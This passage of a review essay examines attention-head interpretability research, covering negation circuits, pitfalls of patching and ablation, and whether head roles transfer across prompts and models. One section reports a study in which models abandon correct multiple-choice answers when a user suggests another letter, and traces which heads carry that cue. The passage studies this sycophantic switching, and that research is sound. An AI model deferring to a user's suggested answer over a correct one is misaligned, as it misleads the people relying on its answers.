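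Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, make the most direct claim for negation heads. They conclude that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, notably 5.11 and 4.4, "implement logical polarity". They used 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and the score

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

where $t$ is a target word. They count a positive score as a failure. But if the target is "France" and the sentence begins "Paris is not the capital of", a model that handles negation correctly should make "France" less likely, which gives a positive score. GPT-2 "failed" on every sentence about capitals, with an average score of 2.04, so "not" typically made the target about eight times less likely.

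The same problem affects their interventions. When they set the chosen heads to zero in the negated sentence, the score rose, meaning the target became even less likely after "not". They interpret this as damage, but it looks more like an improvement. They then tried what they call a rescue, inserting the heads' outputs from the affirmative sentence, and the score moved even further from its original value. On a separate set of 360 natural sentence pairs, zeroing the heads lowered the score only from 0.762 to 0.755. The experiment shows that these heads affect the word after a negation in the researchers' templates, but gives no good reason to think that they apply "not".

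### Models that respond to "not" and still get it wrong

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested whether models process negation by suppression or by constructing a new representation. They wrote 162 questions of the form "X that is not Y is", each in four wordings, for 648 items. Each item pairs a negated prompt with an affirmative one, and each prompt has one right answer. For example, the answer to "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" is "frog", and the answer to its negated counterpart is "dog".

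Six open models of roughly 7 billion parameters preferred the right answer on 92–97% of affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of pairs of affirmative and negated prompts, "not" shifted the logit difference between the two answers in the right direction. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 6 logits in the affirmative prompt and by 1 in the negated prompt, the model has responded to "not" but still prefers the wrong answer.

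Zhou and colleagues suspected that accuracy near 50% came from a bias towards the affirmative answer rather than from guessing. They tested versions of one model, OLMo-2, saved at different stages of training. Its accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply, which random guessing would not cause, then rose and levelled off.

To find the source of the bias, the researchers used an ablation they call Attention Sink, which lets a position attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker that carries no information about the prompt. Attention then can't bring in anything from the other words, but the MLPs still work. They chose these two tokens because the last position already gave them 64–80% of its attention on average, so the ablation should disturb the model less than setting outputs to zero.

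Zhou and colleagues applied the restriction to every layer from a chosen one to the last. With the best starting layer for each model, which was always in the second half, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. They conclude that late "shortcut" heads promote words that often occur with the negated word, regardless of whether the prompt contains "not".

The result supports a claim about late attention as a whole, but not about particular heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best starting layer was the 17th of 32, so the ablation restricted 512 of the model's 1,024 heads. The researchers also chose that layer using the same prompts on which they report the improvement, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. About a third of the answers stayed wrong, so late attention can't be the only problem.

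### How "not gas" becomes "solid"

Zhou and colleagues then traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B respond to "not". They propose these steps:

1. Early attention copies "not" to the last token of Y.
2. The model builds a vector that represents "not Y" as a whole.
3. Attention in the middle layers sends this vector to the last position and, to a lesser degree, suppresses words related to Y.
4. Later MLPs turn the vector into particular answers.

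For the copying step, they trained a simple classifier on the residual stream at Y. By layer 4, it could distinguish negated from affirmative prompts almost perfectly. This is weak evidence about negation in particular, because any head that carries forward some information about a nearby word would make the prompts distinguishable.

The evidence for the middle layers is causal. In Llama, restricting attention at the last position in a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. The same restriction around layer 17 improved accuracy, and in much later layers it made little difference. Path patching, with attention outputs from the affirmative prompt, also pointed to the middle layers. Both methods intervened on the combined output of all the heads in several layers.

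Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to these layers' attention outputs to see what the layers write. For "not gas" the outputs promoted "solid", for "not in Asia" they promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they promoted "inland". A language model then labelled the ten most promoted tokens in each of nine layers. In more than 80% of items, it found at least one token related to "not Y" in at least one layer. It found words related to Y among the most suppressed tokens in more than 30% of items. Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues infer that the model they studied both suppresses Y and constructs a representation of "not Y", but relies more on construction.

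These percentages are a poor measure of how much each mechanism contributes, because they count how often a recognisable word appears, not how much it changes the answer. The standard for a match was also generous. The labelling instructions gave "Remaining" as possible evidence for "not biodegradable", because it could relate to something that doesn't decompose. The researchers labelled only negated prompts, so the counts don't show whether "solid" would also appear after "gas" without "not". It might, because heads that promote a whole category would raise "solid", "liquid" and "gas" together.

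The least well-supported step is how the model builds the "not Y" vector. By the equation above, a head that reads "gas" plus a trace of "not" can't turn the sum into "solid" unless its attention changes or something else has already combined the two. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that addition alone can't explain negation. MLPs at Y, between layer 4 and layer 14, are the obvious candidates for combining them, but the MLPs they examined come after layer 14 and act at the last position. They inspected roughly 50 sparse autoencoder features there for each of about 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable ones, in 8 of the prompts. One, for operating systems that are not open source, promotes "Windows" and ".exe".

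### Questions that already have an answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions with a definite answer from six factual, logical and visual benchmarks. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", which gave 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions. They tested eight models, including the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

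When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these repeats may have occurred because the models treated such an odd question as a mistaken version of the ordinary one. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. When they changed the answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

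Yoon and colleagues traced the successful cases, mainly in Gemma 3-12B. They patched the attention outputs between groups of words and measured how far each patch moved the model's preference back towards the original answer. This shift, called the normalised patching score, is computed from the log-probabilities of the substitute and the original answer. A score of 100% would mean a full return to the preference in the original question.

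The direct path from "not" to the last position had a shift of only 1.3%. The path from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", reached 15.1% in layers 8 to 11. Paths from those words to the last position reached 21.9% in layers 22 to 25. "Not" therefore seems to affect the answer mainly by changing other words' representations first. *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports the same order in Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models, where negation first merges with information about the relation and only then reaches the final position. It finds no separate late mechanism that flips the answer.

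At the last token position, negation changed the residual stream in nearly the same direction for questions with different answers. Yoon and colleagues averaged these changes into one vector and subtracted it from the residual stream on negated questions. In Gemma 3-12B, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Since one vector works for many questions, it probably marks the question as negated without specifying a substitute answer.

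The result is weaker in other models. Subtracting the vector at layer 24 of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct hardly changed how often the original answer appeared (19.6% before, 19.7% after). The vector had an effect at earlier layers, with a shift of 21% at layer 14 on factual questions.

After this signal arrives, the researchers identify three changes in Gemma 3-12B:

- **Weaker retrieval.** Head 31.13 normally attends to words such as "Spain", from which the model retrieves "Madrid". Under negation, its attention to them falls from 36.3% to 8.6%.
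- **A stronger category.** Heads such as 25.8, 31.12 and 26.3 support words of the right kind, such as cities, without choosing a particular one.
- **A substitute.** MLP neurons favour particular candidates, such as "Paris".

Head 25.8 only partly fits the category label. In a small sample, its output supported candidates of the right kind about equally with and without negation (0.069 and 0.081 on the researchers' scale), as expected of a category head. But the head also makes the original answer less likely, since removing it raised that answer's log-probability by 1.47 and lowered the substitute's by 0.49.

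### How far the prompts explain the difference

The two studies seem to disagree about whether models handle negation by building a new representation or mainly by suppressing the old answer. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because their prompts require models to do different things.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | An animal that is not an amphibian is a | What is not the capital of Spain? |
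| What the answer must avoid | a group that the prompt names | a single answer that the model has to retrieve |
| What the model promotes | words that contrast with Y, such as "solid" | other answers of the same kind, such as "Paris" |
| What suppression means | lowering the logits of words related to Y | attending less to words such as "Spain" |
| Proposed cause of errors | late attention favours the affirmative answer | the correction is too weak |

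"Gas" has natural contrasts, so a vector for "not gas" can favour "solid", but "the capital of Spain" has none, so the model can only output another city. Also, "amphibian" is in the prompt, where a head can suppress it, whereas "Madrid" isn't, so the model has to prevent its retrieval or counteract it later. Zhou and colleagues would probably have found less construction of new representations with questions about capitals, and Yoon and colleagues more of it with questions about gases.

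The accounts largely agree on the path that "not" takes. In both, it first changes the representation of other words and then reaches the last position in the middle layers. The layers are also close in Llama 3.1-8B, which both studied. Attention around layer 14 mattered most on Zhou and colleagues' prompts, and subtracting the negation vector had its largest effect at layer 13 in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

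The prompts explain the disagreement about errors less well. The accounts could be reconciled if the late heads that retrieve "Madrid" are the shortcut heads, and negation weakens them without switching them off. In Gemma 3-12B, head 31.13 did keep more of its attention on words such as "Spain" when the model failed (17.2%) than when it succeeded (8.6%). But when Yoon and colleagues removed what five such heads read from these words, the model still repeated its original answer in 94.9% of the failures. Retrieval through these heads therefore accounts for few of the errors on these questions.

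Other differences could matter too. Zhou and colleagues used models without instruction tuning and compared two fixed answers, while Yoon and colleagues used instruction-tuned models that generated open-ended answers. Applying both sets of interventions to both kinds of prompt in one model would separate these explanations.

### Instructions not to mention a word

An instruction such as "Do not mention the Eiffel" also uses "not", but about what the model should write rather than what is true. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, disabled heads one at a time after such instructions and measured how likely the forbidden word became. Of more than 1,000 heads, 29.7% made the word less likely, 26.7% made it more likely and 43.7% had little effect. Between 15 and 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the increase.

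This pattern fits the view that heads only move and suppress tokens. Copying heads can copy a word whenever the prompt mentions it, and copy suppression also works without a "not". The study's neutral prompts omit the whole instruction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of "not" from the effect of mentioning the word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also tests prompts that mention the word without forbidding it. The forbidden word was easier to recover from the models' internal states than a word absent from the prompt, but harder to recover than one mentioned without a prohibition. A few heads, however, showed a stronger effect when the word was forbidden than when it was only mentioned.

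### How much heads and MLPs contribute

Yoon and colleagues also compared heads and MLP neurons directly. For negated questions that the model handled successfully, they restored components to their values from the original question and measured how far the model's preference moved back. The table shows the results for Gemma 3-12B.

| Restored components | Shift towards the original answer | Same number of random components |
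|---|---|---|
| What head 31.13 reads from words such as "Spain" | 0.8% | not reported |
| Five heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 MLP neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both sets | 35.2% | 2.2% |

The five heads clearly matter, but the head that best illustrates weakened retrieval has almost no effect on its own. The heads and neurons together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, so they probably overlap, and part of what the neurons do likely depends on the heads. Together they leave nearly two thirds of the change unexplained. The researchers chose heads by how much their attention changed rather than by how much they affected the answer, so a different five might explain more.

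In failures, the neurons had a much larger effect. Doubling the change that negation makes to the 256 neurons reduced repetition of the original answer from 100% to 58.6%. Also removing the five retrieval heads' contribution reduced it only slightly further, to 57.6%. In successful cases, doubling the neurons' change lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.26 and that of the substitute by 1.06. These neurons seem to suppress at least as much as they promote, so heads are not the only components involved in suppression.

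Features in the residual stream provide some evidence of a more general negation signal. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues found features at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". They used invented words so that the model couldn't rely on facts about the world, and reversed the model's logical state by changing these features. They call the features semantic operators, but changing a feature that only marks a phrase as negated could have the same effect if later components act on the mark. Finding these features also doesn't show which heads or MLPs produce them.

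It is doubtful that any part of these models applies "not" as logic would require, at least for questions like those about capitals. Ruling out "Madrid" should lead to a different result from ruling out "Paris". But in Gemma 3-12B, negation shifted the model's preferences among candidate answers in a similar direction within each category, even when the original answers differed. The shift favoured the answer the model gave most often to negated questions of that kind. When that answer was also the original one, the model changed its answer in only 34.2% of cases, compared with 53.2% otherwise.

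The evidence therefore supports a modest role for heads in negation. They copy information about "not" to other words and to the last position, and some of them attend less to the words from which the model retrieves the original answer. MLPs do much to suppress that answer and select another, and they are the most likely place for "not" to combine with the word it negates. Of the three views, the one that expects a representation spread over several layers fits the evidence best. The deflationary view is right about much of what the heads do, but it leaves out the MLPs. No experiment so far has isolated a head that applies "not" to whatever follows it.

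## What patching and ablation can miss

If no experiment has isolated a head that applies "not", either no such head exists or the experiments can't detect it. Patching and ablation can miss heads that matter, and can make a head look important for reasons unrelated to the task. Both errors affect the dispute about logical heads, because supporters of all three views rely on these methods.

### Heads that can replace each other

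When either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, noising only one of them doesn't change the answer. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) examine how this OR relation affects automated circuit searches. (This is not the Chen group that studied propositional rules.) They also add a third relation to AND and OR, called ADDER, in which each head contributes a separate amount.

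Their toy circuit has two heads, each with a constant output of 1. Let $x$ be the sum of the two outputs, and let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Three choices for the next step give the three relations:

- **AND:** $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$
- **OR:** $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$
- **ADDER:** $\text{ReLU}(x)$, with the second head's output raised to 1.5

Corrupting a head sets its output to zero.

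| Intact heads | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| first only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and corrupts one head. This lowers the AND and ADDER outputs but misses the OR relation, because the OR output stays at 1. Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one head, which raises the OR and ADDER outputs but misses the AND relation, because the AND output stays at 0.

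Most automated searches use noising, and they fail on OR in different ways. ACDC corrupts the first head it tests, finds no change and permanently removes it. The second head then becomes essential, so the search order determines which head stays in the circuit. Learned masks also keep only one head, and which one depends on the masks' starting values. Gradient-based attribution finds neither head, because it estimates each head's effect with everything else intact.

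This makes the resulting circuits partly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues repeated searches on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small with 30 random seeds. For learned-mask circuits of 1,000 connections, two runs differed on average by about 90 more connections with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined.

To fix this, they search in both directions and compare the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND relations, those that only denoising finds belong to OR relations, and those that both find are ADDERs. The two searches need to produce circuits of about the same size, or some ADDER connections are misclassified. On the indirect-object task, the OR relations mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, while the AND relations mostly joined heads with different roles.

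The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the advantage of the combined circuits hard to demonstrate. The similarity is to be expected, because a circuit needs only one head from each OR pair to reproduce the model's behaviour. A high faithfulness score therefore does not guarantee that researchers have found all the heads involved.

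The AND and OR labels also depend on which prompt counts as clean. Suppose a model outputs "are" only if two heads both carry a plural signal, and otherwise outputs "is". The heads are in an AND relation if the plural prompt is the clean one. If the singular prompt is, the same heads in the same model are in an OR relation, because either head's singular signal is enough for "is".

### Later components that compensate

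Some redundancy appears only after researchers damage the model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

The study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of the original.

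In the paper's examples, removing one attention layer caused a later one, layer 20, to add more to the answer's score. Some late MLPs that normally lower that score also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so nothing in training had directly prepared it for missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define

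$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In several families of models, many late heads showed self-repair on the tokens where they had the largest direct effects. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated, so removing a helpful head made the right token more likely.

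Part of this compensation involves no backup head. Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the other components usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and the division amplifies everything that remains. For a head whose output affects only the final residual stream, the change is

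$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. Rescaling by 2% hides more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. They also trace some self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote, though different neurons do this on different prompts.

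Copy suppression explains part of the backup behaviour on indirect-object sentences. When researchers disable the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing. For heads that write directly to the answer, researchers can compare the ablation effect with the direct effect. This comparison won't help with an early-layer head that locates a rule, since such a head may have almost no direct effect. Researchers can instead freeze the later heads, as path patching does, or remove the suspected backups along with the head.

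### What replaces the missing output

Ablation always replaces a head's output with something, and the choice of replacement affects how the model is disturbed. Rushing and Nanda compared three of them on one head of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head helped most. Resample ablation reduced the divisor $S$ on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them.

The choice of ablation method can reverse a result. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer of the same model sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Only the final normalisation comes after the head in this model, so a backup component can't have caused the increase. A researcher who used only zero ablation could wrongly conclude that the head was working against the right token.

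Tests of whole circuits have the same weakness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

For example, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three different names, so their circuit had to detect the repeated name itself. A set of heads that failed this test could still pass one that used averages from sentences that repeat a name.

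The 13-head logic circuit in Gemma-2-9B passed a fairly lenient test of this kind, because the frozen heads still supplied everything the two prompts had in common. The result doesn't show that the 13 heads could solve the problem if the other heads supplied only average outputs.

The choice of metric, like the choice of ablation, can hide a head. Zhang and Nanda, for example, missed a negative head when they measured probability. Researchers who claim that a circuit is faithful should therefore specify the ablation, the metric, and what information the ablated heads still provide. A result that holds under more than one kind of ablation justifies more confidence in a head's role.

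### Gradient estimates

Attribution patching replaces thousands of interventions with one calculation, but it assumes the metric changes at a constant rate as a head's output changes. Suppose the metric is $a^2$ and patching moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimated change is $2 \times 2 = 4$, while the true change is $9 - 1 = 8$.

If $\delta$ is the change in a head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the error is

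$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. For MLP neurons, correcting only for the curvature of the neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse.

The clearest case is head 4.11 of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Patching it gives an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. The gradient estimate of that effect is 0.174, too small by a factor of 4.4. The head ranks 27th by this estimate, so a search that kept only the top 20 would miss it.

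The proposed remedy adds the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, which takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. This raises the estimate for head 4.11 to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also signals that the estimate may be inaccurate. This ratio, the reliability score, is $0.230/0.174 \approx 1.32$ for head 4.11, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In a test on Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of all flagged components were that inaccurate.

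The correction can also overshoot when patching changes a head's output a lot. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the correction increased the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. It is therefore safer to screen heads with gradients and then directly patch the few that a claim depends on.

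Scoring heads more accurately doesn't make the labels for their roles more accurate. The same paper calls head 10.7 a name mover and head 9.9 a negative name mover, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' classification.

### Effects that appear only when two heads change

Denoising and noising can both miss an interaction if researchers patch only one head at a time. Kadu and colleagues explain why with two lines on a graph. Suppose head A feeds head B, and the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their respective outputs.

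1. Patching A lets B recompute. If the connection is linear, every state the experiment reaches lies on the line $b = ma + c$.
2. Patching B leaves A at its clean value $a_0$, so every state lies on the vertical line $a = a_0$.

Now take any hypothesis about how the answer depends on $a$ and $b$, and add a multiple of

$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The second factor is zero on the first line, and the first factor is zero on the second, so the old and new hypotheses predict the same result for every experiment that patches one head at a time.

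For example, let $a_0 = 0$ and let B's output equal A's, so $g = a(b - a)$. Patching A to 1 also moves $b$ to 1, so $g$ stays at 0. Patching B to 3 leaves $a$ at 0, so $g$ is again 0. Patching both gives $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, so $g$ is 2.

In real models the states scatter around the first line, so the interaction is faint but not invisible. Kadu and colleagues measured how faint in 185 runs on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, patching the outputs of pairs of attention layers. In 171 of these runs, the mean square of $g$ was more than ten times larger when they patched both layers together than when they patched them separately. This result concerns what an experiment could detect and doesn't show that the models contain such interactions.

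To find out whether a particular pair of heads interacts, researchers need four measurements. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when A's output is $u$ and B's is $v$, with 0 standing for the clean output. The four-point contrast is

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

If patching B raises the logit difference by 0.5 whether or not A has changed, $T$ is zero. If the increase is 0.5 before A changes but only 0.2 afterwards, $T$ is −0.3. Patching one head at a time doesn't usually give $Y(u, v)$ or $Y(u, 0)$, because B recomputes when A changes.

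This test produced the 2.62% figure for S-inhibition heads and name movers. The figure is an average within each run, and individual combinations could differ more: in the median run, the largest contrast was 17.4% of the name mover's typical effect. A replication on 24 new prompts met the researchers' criteria for a small interaction in all eight sentence templates. The researchers could not determine how the result compared with control heads, because most control contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

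The result supports adding up the effects of these heads, but it covers only part of the mechanism. The experiment forced the name mover's output to chosen values, so it could not test whether the S-inhibition heads change that output. The evidence for that step is still Wang and colleagues' path patching.

The extra measurements also seem hard to avoid. When Kadu and colleagues tried to predict the contrasts with a cubic model fitted to single-head data, the median error was 7.45 logits, whereas assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010.

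### Directions that open a dormant route

Some interventions replace only one direction in an activation. This looks more precise than patching a whole head or MLP, but it can produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units. One version works like this:

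- Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output.
- Unit 2 is always 0, but the output would include twice its value.
- Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output.

The network's output equals its input, and only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Suppose researchers run the network on the input 1 and patch the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally, using its value from a run on the input 3. Unit 1 is 2 higher in the second run, and unit 2 is unchanged. The patch copies only the part of this difference that lies along the chosen direction, which raises both units by 1. The output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, as if they had patched unit 3. The direction seems to carry the input to the output, although unit 1 is disconnected from the output and unit 2 is normally inactive.

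The effect also occurs in GPT-2 Small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP on the indirect-object task. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's entire output, which includes that direction, raised it by 8%.

One check is to patch only the part of the direction that connects to later components. If the effect stays about the same, a dormant route is unlikely to be the cause. In the three-unit network, this means patching only unit 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Researchers can also compare how much ordinary examples vary along the connected and unconnected parts, since a dormant part hardly varies.

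Comparing the effect of patching the direction with that of patching the whole component is simpler but not conclusive, because another direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also had a larger effect than the whole component. The number direction in head 13.7 of Pythia-1B is less concerning because it had nearly the same effect as the head's full output. Learned directions, like those Boguraev and colleagues used for filler-gap sentences, need more care because training selects them for changing the answer. The size of the patch doesn't help identify the problem. A learned patch is no larger than the natural difference between the two activations, but *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that it can still activate a dormant route.

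Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Whether that answers the objection depends on the claim being made. Researchers can use a direction that works through a dormant route to control the model, but it is poor evidence of how the model reaches its answer without intervention.

### Comparing chosen heads with random ones

A patch can also change an answer because almost any patch of that size in those layers would change it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch answers when the user adds a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They call a head a reader if it usually attends most to the suggested letter, and a writer if it mostly attends elsewhere but patching it reverses many of these switches.

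In Gemma-2-2b, the researchers replaced the outputs of three reader heads with their outputs on the prompt without the cue. This reversed 17 of 76 switches, but doing the same to three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10. The 17 reversals are therefore weaker evidence that the reader heads carry the user's suggestion than they would seem without this comparison.

They then froze the writers at their values from the prompt with the cue. Patching the readers now reversed only 1 switch instead of 17, as one would expect if the readers act through the writers. But the number also fell for the random heads, from 10 to 3, so the writers evidently pass on the effects of other heads too.

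Comparison with random heads can also strengthen a claim. In three larger models, patching the eight highest-ranked heads together reversed 69–92% of switches, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

The result also depends on where the random components come from. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues compared two models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made their answers more sensitive to the cue. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between a model's two versions moved each version 61–73% of the way towards the other's sensitivity. In one of the models, Tulu-3-8B, swapping some random sets of layers had as large an effect (63–74%).

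Those sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer head. When the researchers drew new sets that avoided the middle layers and the layers with readers or the main writer, every set moved the models by less than 30%. The first controls were too strict because they contained part of the mechanism. Controls from distant layers can be too lenient, because patching any heads there may do little. It helps to draw many random sets that match the proposed circuit in size and layers, and to report the range of their effects and whether they overlap with the circuit.

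### Necessary heads that are not sufficient

Even heads that have a clearly larger effect than random ones may be only one necessary part of a much larger computation. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) found such heads in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested the models with questions such as whether one object was to the left or right of another.

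They patched each head with its output on an image in which the objects had swapped places, then ranked the heads by the patch's effect. They used mean ablation to test whether the top heads were necessary and sufficient, on a scale from 0 for a model with every head ablated to 1 for the full model.

Stöhr and colleagues found that removing 7 of Ministral3-3B's 832 heads left less than 10% of the effect, but keeping only those 7 restored none of it. In all three language models they tested, the sufficiency score rose above 0.5 only when 71–100% of the heads were intact. They conclude that no small set of heads performs the task alone.

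The necessary heads carry relevant information. Amplifying, in a few of them, the signal that distinguishes opposite positions improved Ministral's accuracy on these questions by an average of 6.5 percentage points. But the model also has to work out which objects the question mentions and where they are in the image. Mean ablation removes much of the information needed for those steps, so this is a harder test of sufficiency than the one the logic circuit in Gemma-2-9B passed.

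The seven heads could therefore be a bottleneck that passes on a relation computed elsewhere, and so could the heads whose removal makes a model fail at logic problems.

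## Whether head roles carry over to other prompts and models

Most role labels come from a single family of prompts. Wang and colleagues based the label "S-inhibition head" on 15 sentence templates, and Hong and colleagues based "decision head" on problems with two rules and three facts. Such a label may describe what the head does in general or only what it does on those prompts.

Researchers have tested whether head roles carry over by changing the wording of a task, the task itself, the stage of training and the model. The algorithm (the series of steps that leads to the answer) and the particular head that performs a step can each carry over without the other.

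### New wording for the same task

The published algorithm for indirect-object sentences discards the name that occurs twice and outputs the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. One version inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", which makes Mary, the right answer, the most repeated name. The table shows the average logit differences.

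| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model still favours "Mary", by odds of about 8 to 1 with two occurrences and 3 to 1 with three. The published circuit does even better than the full model because researchers test it by mean-ablating every path outside it. This leaves the second "John" as the only word with an intact path through the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, and always suppresses "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

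When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads and no others. Each extra "Mary" added 10 connections to the original 110. So the heads carry over, but the published algorithm is incomplete because it doesn't specify which of two repeated names to discard. The order of the names seems to matter. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

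A head can also keep its role while relying on different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt by identifying the signals that make each head attend where it does. In GPT-2 Small, these circuits form two clusters, depending on whether the right name comes before or after the other one. Name mover 9.9 copies the right name in both clusters, but the signals that feed its query differ so much between clusters that their cosine similarity is negative. If the right name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 attends to the name with that mark. If it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and the researchers consider them suggestive.

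The results also differ between models and languages. In Pythia-160M, the circuits cluster by surface wording instead of by the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, translated prompts use many of the same components, but some signals are specific to each language.

Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy a word from an earlier sequence, and varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but these connections also helped on words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency bands preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Comparing lists of components therefore can't show that a mechanism has failed to transfer. Researchers have to run the old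 circuit on the new prompts and check, as Nainani and colleagues did, that the ablation isn't supplying the answer.

### New tasks

The circuits that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium for the indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks contain 32 heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. Both circuits detect a repeated word, a name in the first task and an object in the second, and both end with mover heads that copy the answer. But the indirect-object circuit uses three inhibition heads to direct the movers away from the repeated name, while the coloured-objects circuit uses three "content gatherer" heads to give the movers information about which object the question is about.

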